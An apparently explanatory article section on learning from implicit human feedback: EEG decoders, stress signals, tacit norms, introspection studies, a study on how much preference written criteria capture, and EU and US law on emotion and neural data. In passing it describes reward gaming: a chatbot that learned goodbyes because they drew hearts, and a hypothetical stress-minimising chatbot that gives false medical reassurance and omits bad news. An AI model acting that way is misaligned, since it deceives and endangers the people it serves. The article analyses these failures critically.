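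They paired the sentences and labelled the positive one as preferred. A decoder based on an 8-billion-parameter language model then learned to score the preferred sentence higher, using the same kind of penalty as an ordinary reward model. The table shows its accuracy on new sentences for two versions of that language model.

| Input to the decoder | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
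| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The noise test rules out the possibility that any extra input would have helped, so the EEG evidently contained information about the sentences. But 79% is low for a modern language model on sentences that the researchers had chosen to be clearly positive, negative or neutral. This is probably because the model had only a few hundred to learn from. A text model with more training might not have needed the EEG.

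Harada and Oseki next used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019. It did at least as well as a model trained on the same number of pairs labelled from people's ratings, as measured by an AI judge that chose the more positive film review. Given the start of a negative review, in which the reviewer asked whether anyone needs a 77-minute film, the trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film.

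The labels never recorded what the 12 readers preferred. A reader might enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than bland praise for a good one, but the researchers would label the praise as preferred. The experiment therefore shows that EEG can help detect a sentence's sentiment, which the words also convey, but not that EEG reveals what readers want from a language model.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is a more direct test. Researchers recorded the EEG of twenty-one people while they compared pairs of answers from AI models that take images and text. The signals contained some information about which answer people preferred, and they matched people's own labels better than labels from an AI. Real EEG consistently did better than random noise, but adding it to existing reward models didn't improve them.

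These two results are compatible because a weak signal can contain information and still make almost no difference to accuracy. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 60% chance of being preferred, while an EEG decoder that is right 55% of the time points to B. If their errors are independent, combining them still gives A a 55% chance, so the prediction doesn't change. The decoder can change the prediction only when the reward model gives A a chance between 45% and 55%. More precise recordings or a better way of combining the two might help, but so far EEG hasn't improved prediction on the task that most resembles chatbot feedback.

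Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used EEG while a system was running instead of for training. Ten people each rated 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The best decoder predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy, using EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the key press to avoid picking up finger movement. But the researchers had people rate each image twice and discarded those with inconsistent ratings, which removed the doubtful cases that a real system would have to handle.

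In the next experiment, when the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt for another attempt. People's ratings rose for all seven image generators. For Qwen-image-plus, the average rating rose from 3.31 to 4.01 out of 5, and the share of satisfactory images rose from 39% to 80%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so we can't tell how much the EEG contributed. The language model might also have improved the images by revising every one, without using the EEG. But knowing when to stop is useful even if the revisions don't make the images any better. Suppose each new image has the same 39% chance of being satisfactory, and the decoder is right 80% of the time. With up to five new attempts, about 70% of the final images would be satisfactory, because the system would usually stop at a good one.

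The EEG decoder learned to reproduce a two-way rating, so it provides no more information than a key press would, and it is less accurate. It could matter a great deal to people who can't press a key or speak, and Zhang and colleagues designed it with them in mind. But all ten participants were healthy, so the researchers still need to test it with those users.

### When the right answer is stressful

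Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain. One answer warns that it could be a heart attack and urges him to call an ambulance. Another praises his fitness and assures him that he has only strained a muscle. The warning raises his pulse and makes him sweat, while the flattery calms him.

If a developer trained the chatbot only to minimise stress, it would learn to give the flattering answer, leave out side effects, describe tumours vaguely and change the subject when someone asked about their chances of survival. Like the chatbot that learned to say goodbye because goodbyes attracted hearts, it would score well on the measure without producing the good outcome the measure was supposed to indicate.

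Adding a reward for accuracy helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose the truthful answer scores 1 for accuracy and the false reassurance scores 0. On a scale where 1 is completely calm, the reassurance leaves readers at 0.8, a warning about a mild illness at 0.3, and a warning about a serious illness at 0.05. As in the driving experiment, the total reward is λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × calm.

| Weight on accuracy (λ) | Warning, mild illness | Warning, serious illness | False reassurance |
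|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

At 0.25, the weight that suited the simulated car, the chatbot would give false reassurance in both cases. At 0.40, it would be honest about mild illnesses but falsely reassure people with serious ones. A developer who tested it only on mild illnesses would see nothing wrong. Increasing the weight to 0.50 fixes this example, but the accuracy score would also have to detect omissions. Otherwise, the chatbot could keep both scores high by stating only true and comforting facts.

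The man's stress may still indicate that the warning was needlessly blunt or wrong. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a doctor's opinion of the facts, a comparison with a gentler version of the same answer, and the man's own view once the shock has passed. The table shows the expected results.

| What happened | Doctor's opinion of the answer | Stress with gentler wording | The man's view a month later |
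|---|---|---|---|
| Justified warning, well put | Correct | About the same | Glad that it warned him |
| Justified warning, too blunt | Correct | Lower | Glad of the facts, unhappy with the wording |
| Unjustified warning | Wrong | May be lower | Annoyed by the needless worry |
| False reassurance | Wrong | Already low | Wishes that it had warned him |

The doctor should judge the answer by what the man had told the chatbot, not by the outcome. Chest pain often has a harmless cause, and a warning can be right even if the hospital sends him home. His later view is also imperfect evidence, because he may resent a justified warning that put him in hospital for a night, or never find out that a reassurance was false.

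Stress measurements are most useful for comparing answers that a doctor has already judged equally accurate and complete. If readers are calmer with one version and understand the danger just as well, the developer has a good reason to prefer it. The developer should also check that those readers are just as likely to call an ambulance, since some of the stress may prompt people to act.

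## Standards and social norms people cannot put into words

Almost anyone can tell whether a warning about chest pain is tactful, but few people could write down what tact requires. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of understanding tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face at once but can't list the features they go by.

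The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge by where it comes from. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, comes from the body's interaction with the physical world. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group. This collective knowledge is hard to write down partly because the group keeps changing its practices. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of love letters. If everyone learned a formula for writing them, a letter that followed it would no longer seem genuine.

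People leave some norms unstated because they seem too obvious or too awkward to mention, so not every unstated norm is tacit in this sense.

| Situation | Too obvious to mention | Awkward to mention | Hard for anyone to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing near someone | Don't lean on strangers in a queue | You step back because of a colleague's breath | How much closer to stand in a noisy room |
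| Interrupting | Interrupt if the building is on fire | The manager expects junior staff to wait | Which pause means that a speaker has finished |
| Writing a condolence letter | Don't ask for the money he owed you | The family would rather nobody mentioned how he died | Why one sincere sentence sounds hollow and another doesn't |

Developers can uncover an obvious norm by showing people a breach of it, because most people can immediately say what went wrong. Anonymous questions help with norms that are awkward to state. Neither method works when people don't know what their standard is, but if they keep agreeing with each other about new examples, they probably share one.

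### Do people know why they chose?

People can usually give a reason for preferring one draft to another, but the reason may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they work out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

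People also named causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. Both groups apparently relied on a shared idea of what ought to be moving.

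Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions turned out to be no better. The stockings did not differ in quality, so the question pushed shoppers to invent a difference, and the result may not apply to preferences that have a real basis.

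*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they are aware of the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one, without knowing that its position had swayed her. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a developer writing a rubric, which has to list what influences people's judgements.

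More recent evidence suggests that people often do know those influences. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

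About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't only inferring them from their own behaviour.

These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, because participants were given all nine attributes and only had to say how much each one, such as the kitchen, had mattered. Someone who finds a condolence letter hollow has to identify the attribute responsible before she can weight it. People may be good at weighting criteria they are given but much worse at identifying those criteria themselves.

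### Can explaining a preference change it?

Asking people for reasons may also affect their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained their choice of degree subject. The ratings of students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other group. In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses, and those who introspected first also agreed less with expert opinion.

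Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words and judge by that. A student might like a jam, notice while writing about it that it is lumpy, and rate it lower even though the lumps had not bothered her.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have misremembered some of the jams. In an early version of the study, five people wrote their reasons straight after each tasting and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to be conclusive. Students also need not like the same jams as experts.

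In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the standard, rather than expert opinion. Forty-three women chose a poster to take home from a selection of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous designs. Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others, although both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them. This is better evidence that explaining can lead people away from what they want, but the sample was small and came from one university.

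A much larger experiment found that writing down reasons had almost no effect on political opinions. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the UK about six issues and had half of them write their reasons before stating their positions. On average, this didn't make their opinions more stable or bring them closer together. Opinions on different issues were slightly more consistent with each other in one sample, but not in a second.

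Blumenau's experiment used a different subject from the earlier ones and didn't measure later satisfaction, so it doesn't refute them. Wilson and colleagues expected giving reasons to change people's minds mainly when they know little about a subject, and many voters have already heard the arguments about taxes. A labeler comparing two condolence letters may be more like the jam tasters, with a clear reaction but few words for it. Developers can record the labeler's choice before asking for the reason, so that explaining the choice doesn't change it.

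### Comparing written criteria with examples

If people can't fully state a standard, a language model might still be able to write it down after analysing many of their choices. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from Stanford University, tested how much of people's preferences such written criteria can capture. The researchers collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

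The study used judgements people had already made, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a story, instead of asking anyone to compare texts. About 295 million of these judgements were votes on jokes or reactions to news organisations' tweets, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. The 42 prediction tasks are more informative because they cover all seven fields.

For each task, the researchers built three predictors.

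| Predictor | What it receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Results of automatic checks | How many failing tests a code change fixes |
| Programs and written criteria | The same kind of results, plus a language model's scores | Whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud |
| Full predictor | The text itself, along with the scores | The whole story |

All three learned from the same past judgements. The researchers used four automatic methods to find criteria. In one, a language model looked at texts that had succeeded or failed and proposed criteria that might explain the difference. The researchers then refined the instructions for scoring each criterion, kept the most useful criteria, and trained a model to combine them. For the full predictor, they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the texts.

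A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on Reddit stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full predictor scored 0.792. The criteria captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the preference the full predictor could detect. The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that written criteria don't capture.

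A full predictor can also use clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. The researchers removed or corrected for the clues they found, which lowered the full predictor's score on the Reddit stories by about 0.05. They estimated the gap for that task at 34–43%.

| Field | Share of predictable preference that criteria missed |
|---|---|
| Fiction and academic peer review | 34–39% |
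| Software | 8–28%, depending on the task |
| Mathematics | 8–26%, depending on the task |
| Journalism and law | 15% or less |
| Humour | About 15% for votes on jokes |

The gap exists in mathematics even though a program can check a proof. People who ask a question want an answer they can follow. On a question-and-answer site, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept, scoring at most 0.55, while written criteria such as clarity and brevity scored about 0.65.

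### Could better criteria close the gap?

The gap would mean little if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. They estimated the value of the missing ones by capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every fish in a new catch already has a tag from an earlier one, few untagged fish remain in the lake. Similarly, if a search keeps proposing criteria that it has already found, few new ones remain. The estimate of their remaining value is

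G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the last round of searching and μ is the share of proposals in that round that were new. If the last round raised the score by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, all further rounds together should add about 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668.

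The researchers checked the formula by pretending to stop their searches early at 30 points, and the gains after each point never exceeded the estimate. But the formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, and it can't account for a criterion that no language model would propose. No experts wrote rubrics for the study, so an experienced fiction editor might close some of the gap.

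Better scoring instructions and more capable AI judges helped only a little, and more flexible ways of combining the scores made no difference. Two people then read texts that got much higher ratings from the full predictor than from the criteria. They often noticed clear writing or a surprising turn, and sometimes a new idea. These qualities aren't hard to name, but they may be hard to score, because a judge that reads one paper at a time can't easily tell whether its idea is new to the field. The full predictor had learned from thousands of other papers. Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge not having read those papers, rather than from standards people can't put into words.

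"Articulable" in this study also means that a language model can write and score a criterion, whether or not the people who made the judgements could have stated it. Many people can't explain why a joke is funny, but criteria about misdirection and how easily a joke would spread predicted votes quite well. Similarly, no shopper in the stockings study mentioned position, although the researchers could describe its effect in one sentence.

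### Larger groups and unstated standards

The gap between the criteria and the full predictor tended to be larger in tasks where more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). In academia, the criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The difference was larger in fiction, where the criteria captured everything the full predictor could detect about which stories experts put on best-of lists, but only 57% of what it could detect about readers' votes.

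This is what one would expect if the missing preference were Collins's collective tacit knowledge. But the researchers didn't vary the number of judges while keeping everything else the same. A prize jury has to agree on a winner and often defend its decision, which may favour work with qualities that are easy to describe, while readers who vote on a story don't have to justify their choice. Having to give reasons could therefore explain some of the difference, regardless of group size.

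Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they don't claim that it measures tacit knowledge. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that people hold the missing standards in the way Polanyi or Collins described. They also didn't separate somatic from collective knowledge or, in most tasks, shared standards from differences between individual judges. The records they used are imperfect too, because citations partly measure attention and a software maintainer may reject good code that isn't a priority.

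### What happens when criteria decide

The gap affects which texts a system selects. When the two predictors disagreed about which paper in a group was likely the most cited, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often as the written criteria. For stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. The full predictor's picks were at least slightly better on average in 13 of 16 tasks.

The researchers also tested what is lost when a developer rewards written criteria. They generated 18 responses to each prompt, using three families of language models and several styles of instruction, and added real human responses. On average, the response that scored highest on the full predictor ranked above about 70% of the responses on the written criteria. The response that scored highest on the criteria ranked above only about 60% on the full predictor. Selecting by the criteria therefore sacrificed more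 of the unstated preference than selecting by the full predictor sacrificed of the criteria.

Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to reward escalation and dialogue, while the full predictor favoured rhythm, subtext and ambiguity. For example, when the prompt asked for a story about a necromancer, the criteria scored a scene between a master and an apprentice higher. That scene was half dialogue and had perfect scores for rising tension and payoff, but zero for voice. The full predictor scored a first-person account with a strong voice and no dialogue higher.

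Nobody judged which of these generated stories was better, so the comparison shows only that the predictors disagree. The asymmetry also comes partly from the design, because the full predictor can use the criteria scores as well as patterns that the criteria can't detect. The researchers left training for later work. A direct test would train one model on each predictor's scores and ask readers which model's stories they prefer.

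### Choices over text can hold unstated standards

The full predictor had no access to anyone's voice, face or pulse, so anything it learned beyond the written criteria must have come from texts and from decisions that, like clicks, don't include reasons. A developer who wants a chatbot to write better condolence letters should therefore first try training it on people's choices between letters, alongside any rubric.

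Choices by paid labelers may not work as well as the decisions in this study. Spangher and colleagues suspect that people who know they are taking part in research fall back on standards they can state, and they recommend learning from decisions that people make anyway. They didn't compare these decisions with labelers' choices. Such decisions also aren't available for every norm, since people rarely rate the condolence letters they receive.

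### Norms of space, timing and touch

Offering condolences in person involves norms that a letter doesn't. A visitor has to decide how close to stand to a widow, how long to let a silence last, and whether to put a hand on her arm. Novels and etiquette guides describe these norms, so a language model can learn from text that friends stand closer than strangers. But a general description doesn't establish the right distance for a particular visitor and widow in a crowded hallway.

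Timing is easier to record than distance or touch. A meeting transcript shows that one person spoke after another, but not whether the second speaker waited two seconds or cut in. Adding the start and end time of each remark would show the difference, and voice assistants already have the audio needed to do this. Recording distance and touch requires cameras or other sensors. Spangher and colleagues used only text, so their results don't cover norms about any of the three.

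There is little evidence that systems can learn these standards and norms from people's reactions. The pilot of the robot that adjusted its distance when people showed discomfort had only 12 participants. Bystanders react visibly to many robot errors, but they may not react as visibly to bad manners. Someone who laughs when a robot spills coffee may politely hide her discomfort when it stands too close.

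The three-predictor design could help here too. Researchers could film people talking, track their positions, and try to predict when someone will step back. One predictor would use a fixed rule, such as keeping a metre apart. Another would add written criteria about friendship, noise and crowding, and a third would learn directly from the recordings. If the third did best on people who were not in its training data, it would have learned something the written criteria missed. A fourth predictor, given only a timed transcript, would show whether cameras were necessary. The researchers would need to repeat this in several communities, because a comfortable distance in one may seem cold or intrusive in another.

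### Thick models of value

People might not endorse a norm learned from their behaviour. Edelman and colleagues argue that preference data and written principles both represent people's values poorly, and propose "thick models of value" instead. These would have an explicit structure that separates values from passing tastes and connects those values to reasons and shared norms. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone should say.

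One criticism of preference data is that it leaves out the reasons needed to settle disputes. Two groups may disagree about free speech because one stresses the search for truth and the other human dignity. A system that stores only their opposite rankings has no basis for finding a policy that respects both reasons.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because developers have to decide which ones to collect. To find out whether someone values integrity, they might ask her to choose between telling a painful truth and being kind. They can only think of that question if they already have some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that no method of learning preferences is neutral about values.

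Written principles can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that developers usually leave a language model to decide what the words mean and how the principles fit together. A model told to remove hateful language might ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur. The developer can add an exception, but the next unfamiliar case may need another. People have similar trouble with written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

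Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and few implementations exist. Like rubrics, these models may also miss standards that people can't put into words. If nobody can say why a condolence letter sounds hollow, nobody can write the reasons into an explicit structure. A model could learn the standard from examples, but someone would then have to work out what it had learned and where that belongs in the structure.

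The proposal identifies a risk in relying on examples alone. Reviewers might, without realising it, tend to reject papers in slightly unidiomatic English, even when the writing is clear. A predictor trained on their decisions would learn this prejudice along with their sense of what makes an argument elegant, and both would appear in the articulability gap. To separate them, a developer could collect papers on which the predictor and the written criteria disagree, look for common features, and ask the reviewers whether those features should affect their decisions. The reviewers could then say that they don't want to penalise authors for their first language, even if they can't define elegance.

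## Consent and law on reading faces, bodies and typing

Ratings and comments let people decide what to reveal, but few people can control their pulse or keep track of where their eyes go for ten minutes. A reviewer who refuses to explain why she rejected a paper may still reveal her reaction if a camera records her face as she reads.

Meaningful consent is harder to give for implicit feedback than for written comments. A user can reread a comment before sending it, but when she switches on a heart-rate sensor, she agrees in advance to reveal reactions she hasn't had yet, to answers she hasn't read. Suppose she asks a chatbot how courts divide pensions in a divorce. Her pulse jumps at a sentence about hidden savings, and she presses thumbs-up without comment. She agreed to help improve the chatbot, but the company now has a clue about her marriage that she may not have given anyone else.

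A labeler may also have withheld her judgement on purpose. Some people stay silent because commenting is too much trouble, and would be glad if a system noticed their complaint. Others want to keep an opinion private, such as a labeler who finds an answer insulting to her religion but doesn't want her employer to know what her religion is. A sensor can't distinguish these two kinds of silence. The robot that noticed a possible reaction and asked whether everything was going to plan let people keep a complaint private by answering yes. A system that stores the reaction as a rating removes that choice.

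### Benefits and risks of collection

Few chatbot users press a rating button, and implicit feedback could give those who don't some influence without extra work. It could matter most to people who can't easily type or speak. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes brain sensors and implants that let people control computers, robots and wheelchairs without using their muscles. A paralysed user might be happy to reject a bad answer this way. If she does so deliberately, her brain signal is explicit feedback, which removes most of the consent problem.

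According to Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025), software could use brain and nerve data to infer someone's health, emotions, personality, appetite for risk and memories of specific things. It may later be able to infer more from the same data than it could when the person consented. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on such data, asked KFF Health News "what can you read from it five years from now".

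Workers may have little real choice about being monitored. Privacy International's *Teleperformance monitors workers with AI cameras* recounts how the call-centre company told some staff in 2021 that it would put AI webcams in their homes to watch for breaches of company rules. The system would also mark them as idle if they stopped using the keyboard and mouse. A California State Assembly analysis describes employers who use webcams to judge from workers' faces and movements whether they are paying attention. A labeler who objects to a camera may lose her job, so her agreement is weak evidence that she doesn't mind. The pressure could also distort the data, because people who know that their expressions count will learn to look pleased.

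Face-reading systems may make more errors for some groups than for others. Suppose two groups of readers are each annoyed by 10 of every 100 answers, and a system catches 6 of those 10 in both groups. It also wrongly flags 3 of the other 90 answers for the first group and 18 for the second, whose members frown more when they concentrate. A flag is then right two thirds of the time for the first group but only a quarter of the time for the second. A chatbot trained on these flags would learn to avoid many answers that the second group did not mind.

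*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) contrasts possible gains in public health and commerce with uses such as suppressing dissidents and manipulating voters. Whether the technology helps or harms people depends largely on who holds their data and what power the holder has over them. EU law bases its main distinction on this relationship.

### The EU ban at work and in education

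Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In Recital 44, lawmakers cite the limited reliability of such systems, the risk of discrimination, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Barrett and colleagues found the same limits on reliability for facial expressions.

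The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left it in place. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The guide also mentions two new prohibitions, which Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says have applied since 2 December 2026.

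The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes faces, voices, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeats and EEG, but not the content of written text. Detecting an expression is also allowed, as long as the system doesn't infer an emotion from it.

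| Evidence from a worker | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Inferring annoyance from the words | (no biometric data) |
| Typing | Logging when she typed | Inferring annoyance from her typing rhythm |
| Face | Detecting a smile | Inferring that she is happy |
| Voice | Detecting a raised voice | Inferring that she is angry |
| Gaze | Tracking which lines she read | Inferring that she is anxious |

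Software is therefore allowed to analyse a worker's anger from the words "this answer is infuriating", but not from how hard she hits the keys. This distinction fits the consent problem fairly well, since she chose the words. But Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes that limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and a court could disagree. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission says that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

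The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy, not general monitoring of stress at work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that safety means protecting life and health, not property, and that companies can't reuse the data for anything else. A haulage firm that legally monitored its drivers' fear for safety reasons couldn't pass the recordings to a chatbot developer. The ban doesn't cover tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state, not an emotion. A developer could therefore detect that a labeler is tired and give less weight to her last hour of ratings, though data-protection law would still apply.

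### A paid annotator on camera

Suppose a company in Lyon pays a freelancer to compare chatbot answers at home and films her face as she works. She is probably covered, because the Commission's definition of a workplace includes virtual spaces, contractors and the self-employed. Filming her is not emotion recognition on its own, but using a model to infer from her smile that she is satisfied with answer A would fall under the ban, because satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions. Her consent wouldn't change this, because the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

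The company might argue that it wants to judge the answers, not the worker. The Commission does allow call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, provided the results are never shared with her managers and can't affect her job. But that example is about training a person, and applying it to training a chatbot would be a stretch. The condition would also be hard to meet, because companies check labelers' work for carelessness, and a checker would want to know when a labeler's face seems to contradict her click.

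One argument against applying the ban is that the model predicts preferences without inferring emotions, as did the network that learned from the faces of people watching a simulated taxi. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling emotions "attitudes", and it reads the ban as covering intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a model that uses gaze to predict which answer a reader will choose. A model that only records which answer the reader finished is much safer legally. Predicting gaze from the text alone avoids the issue because it uses no data about the reader.

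The AI Act exempts university experiments whose systems are built solely for scientific research, but that exemption wouldn't protect a company that used the resulting detector on its own labelers.

### A consumer with a voice assistant

The ban does not apply when a woman asks a voice assistant for a recipe at home and it infers from her voice that she is annoyed. In a similar example from the Commission, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its staff's. The call centre has to separate the two voices on the line, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses that it needs safeguards to avoid detecting its workers' emotions.

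If the woman's employer gives her the same assistant for her job, inferring her annoyance becomes illegal. Similarly, the Commission says people may use a language-learning app that recognises emotions on their own, but a school can't require its students to use one. The law is less clear when recognising emotions is a side feature, as in software that mainly transcribes meetings.

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk", which brings extra duties for the companies that build and use it. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028 for many systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act also requires companies to tell people when such a system is used on them.

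The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies and can be stricter in practice. In 2022, the Hungarian data-protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The authority found breaches affecting both customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than specially protected biometric data, which under the GDPR must allow or confirm a person's identification. So a voice-assistant company can't assume that a use is legal just because the AI Act permits it.

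The woman may have agreed to the analysis, but her visitors haven't, and the microphone picks up their sighs as well as hers. Training on her transcribed complaints would avoid inferring anything from tone of voice, although a transcript can also include what the visitors said.

### Laws on neural data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. States have therefore passed their own laws, and by July 2026 Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five that had done so: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Collins (2026) told Vermont's legislature in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that most of the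 early laws added neural data to the "sensitive" categories in an existing consumer privacy law.

Connecticut's law, in force since 1 July 2026, covers information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system", meaning the brain and spinal cord. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* contrasts this with broader definitions that include the peripheral nervous system, the nerves in the rest of the body. Montana's law, in force since 1 October 2025, has one of these broader definitions. According to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025), it covers measurements of either system and data "associated with neural activity". But it exempts "nonneural information", which may well include a pulse reading from a smartwatch.

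A company that wants Connecticut consumers' EEG data for training must first get their clear opt-in consent, without using manipulative design. Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind* lists further duties, including an annual impact assessment and a privacy notice that discloses whether the company will use personal data to train large language models. Colorado also requires opt-in consent. Neither state's consumer privacy law protects people acting as employees, so a labeler who wears an EEG headset at work gets little protection from either.

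California addressed that gap for employees with Assembly Bill 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, which forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to collect neural data or infer anyone's emotional state. The full text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills. Employers could pay up to $500 for each violation. The law permits surveillance "to ensure safety" but makes no exception for consent.

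Unlike the EU's ban, AB 1883's ban on inferring emotions isn't limited to biometric data, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications. Software that searches labelers' written comments for signs of frustration therefore seems to be illegal in California and legal in Europe. But AB 1883 is narrower than the EU's ban in protecting only employees, and many labelers are freelancers. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, also protected independent contractors. The final law defines "employ" broadly, as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", so some freelancers might still qualify.

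Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, supports protecting neural data but argues that this is far from enough, because companies can infer mental activity from data about the rest of the body. The research on feedback supports this, since mouse movements predicted some of what chatbot users preferred, and a mouse log isn't neural data under any of these definitions. A company could avoid most of the state laws just by switching from EEG to typing rhythm, but it couldn't avoid the EU rule that way, because the EU regulates the inference a system makes.

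### Technical safeguards

A company can collect less data by processing signals on the user's own device. A user's phone could analyse a video of her face, send the company only a score such as "80% likely to be dissatisfied", and delete the video. A data breach then can't expose her face. But the company still receives a judgement she may have wanted to keep private, attached to the conversation that prompted it. The EU ban would also still apply at work, because it covers the inference wherever the recording is stored.

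Some systems use federated learning, which keeps even the score on the phone, trains a copy of the model there, and sends back only the changes to the model. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from such changes, so developers often combine the changes from many users and add random noise. More noise protects the data better but makes the model less accurate, which is a serious problem when the signal is weak, as most of these are.

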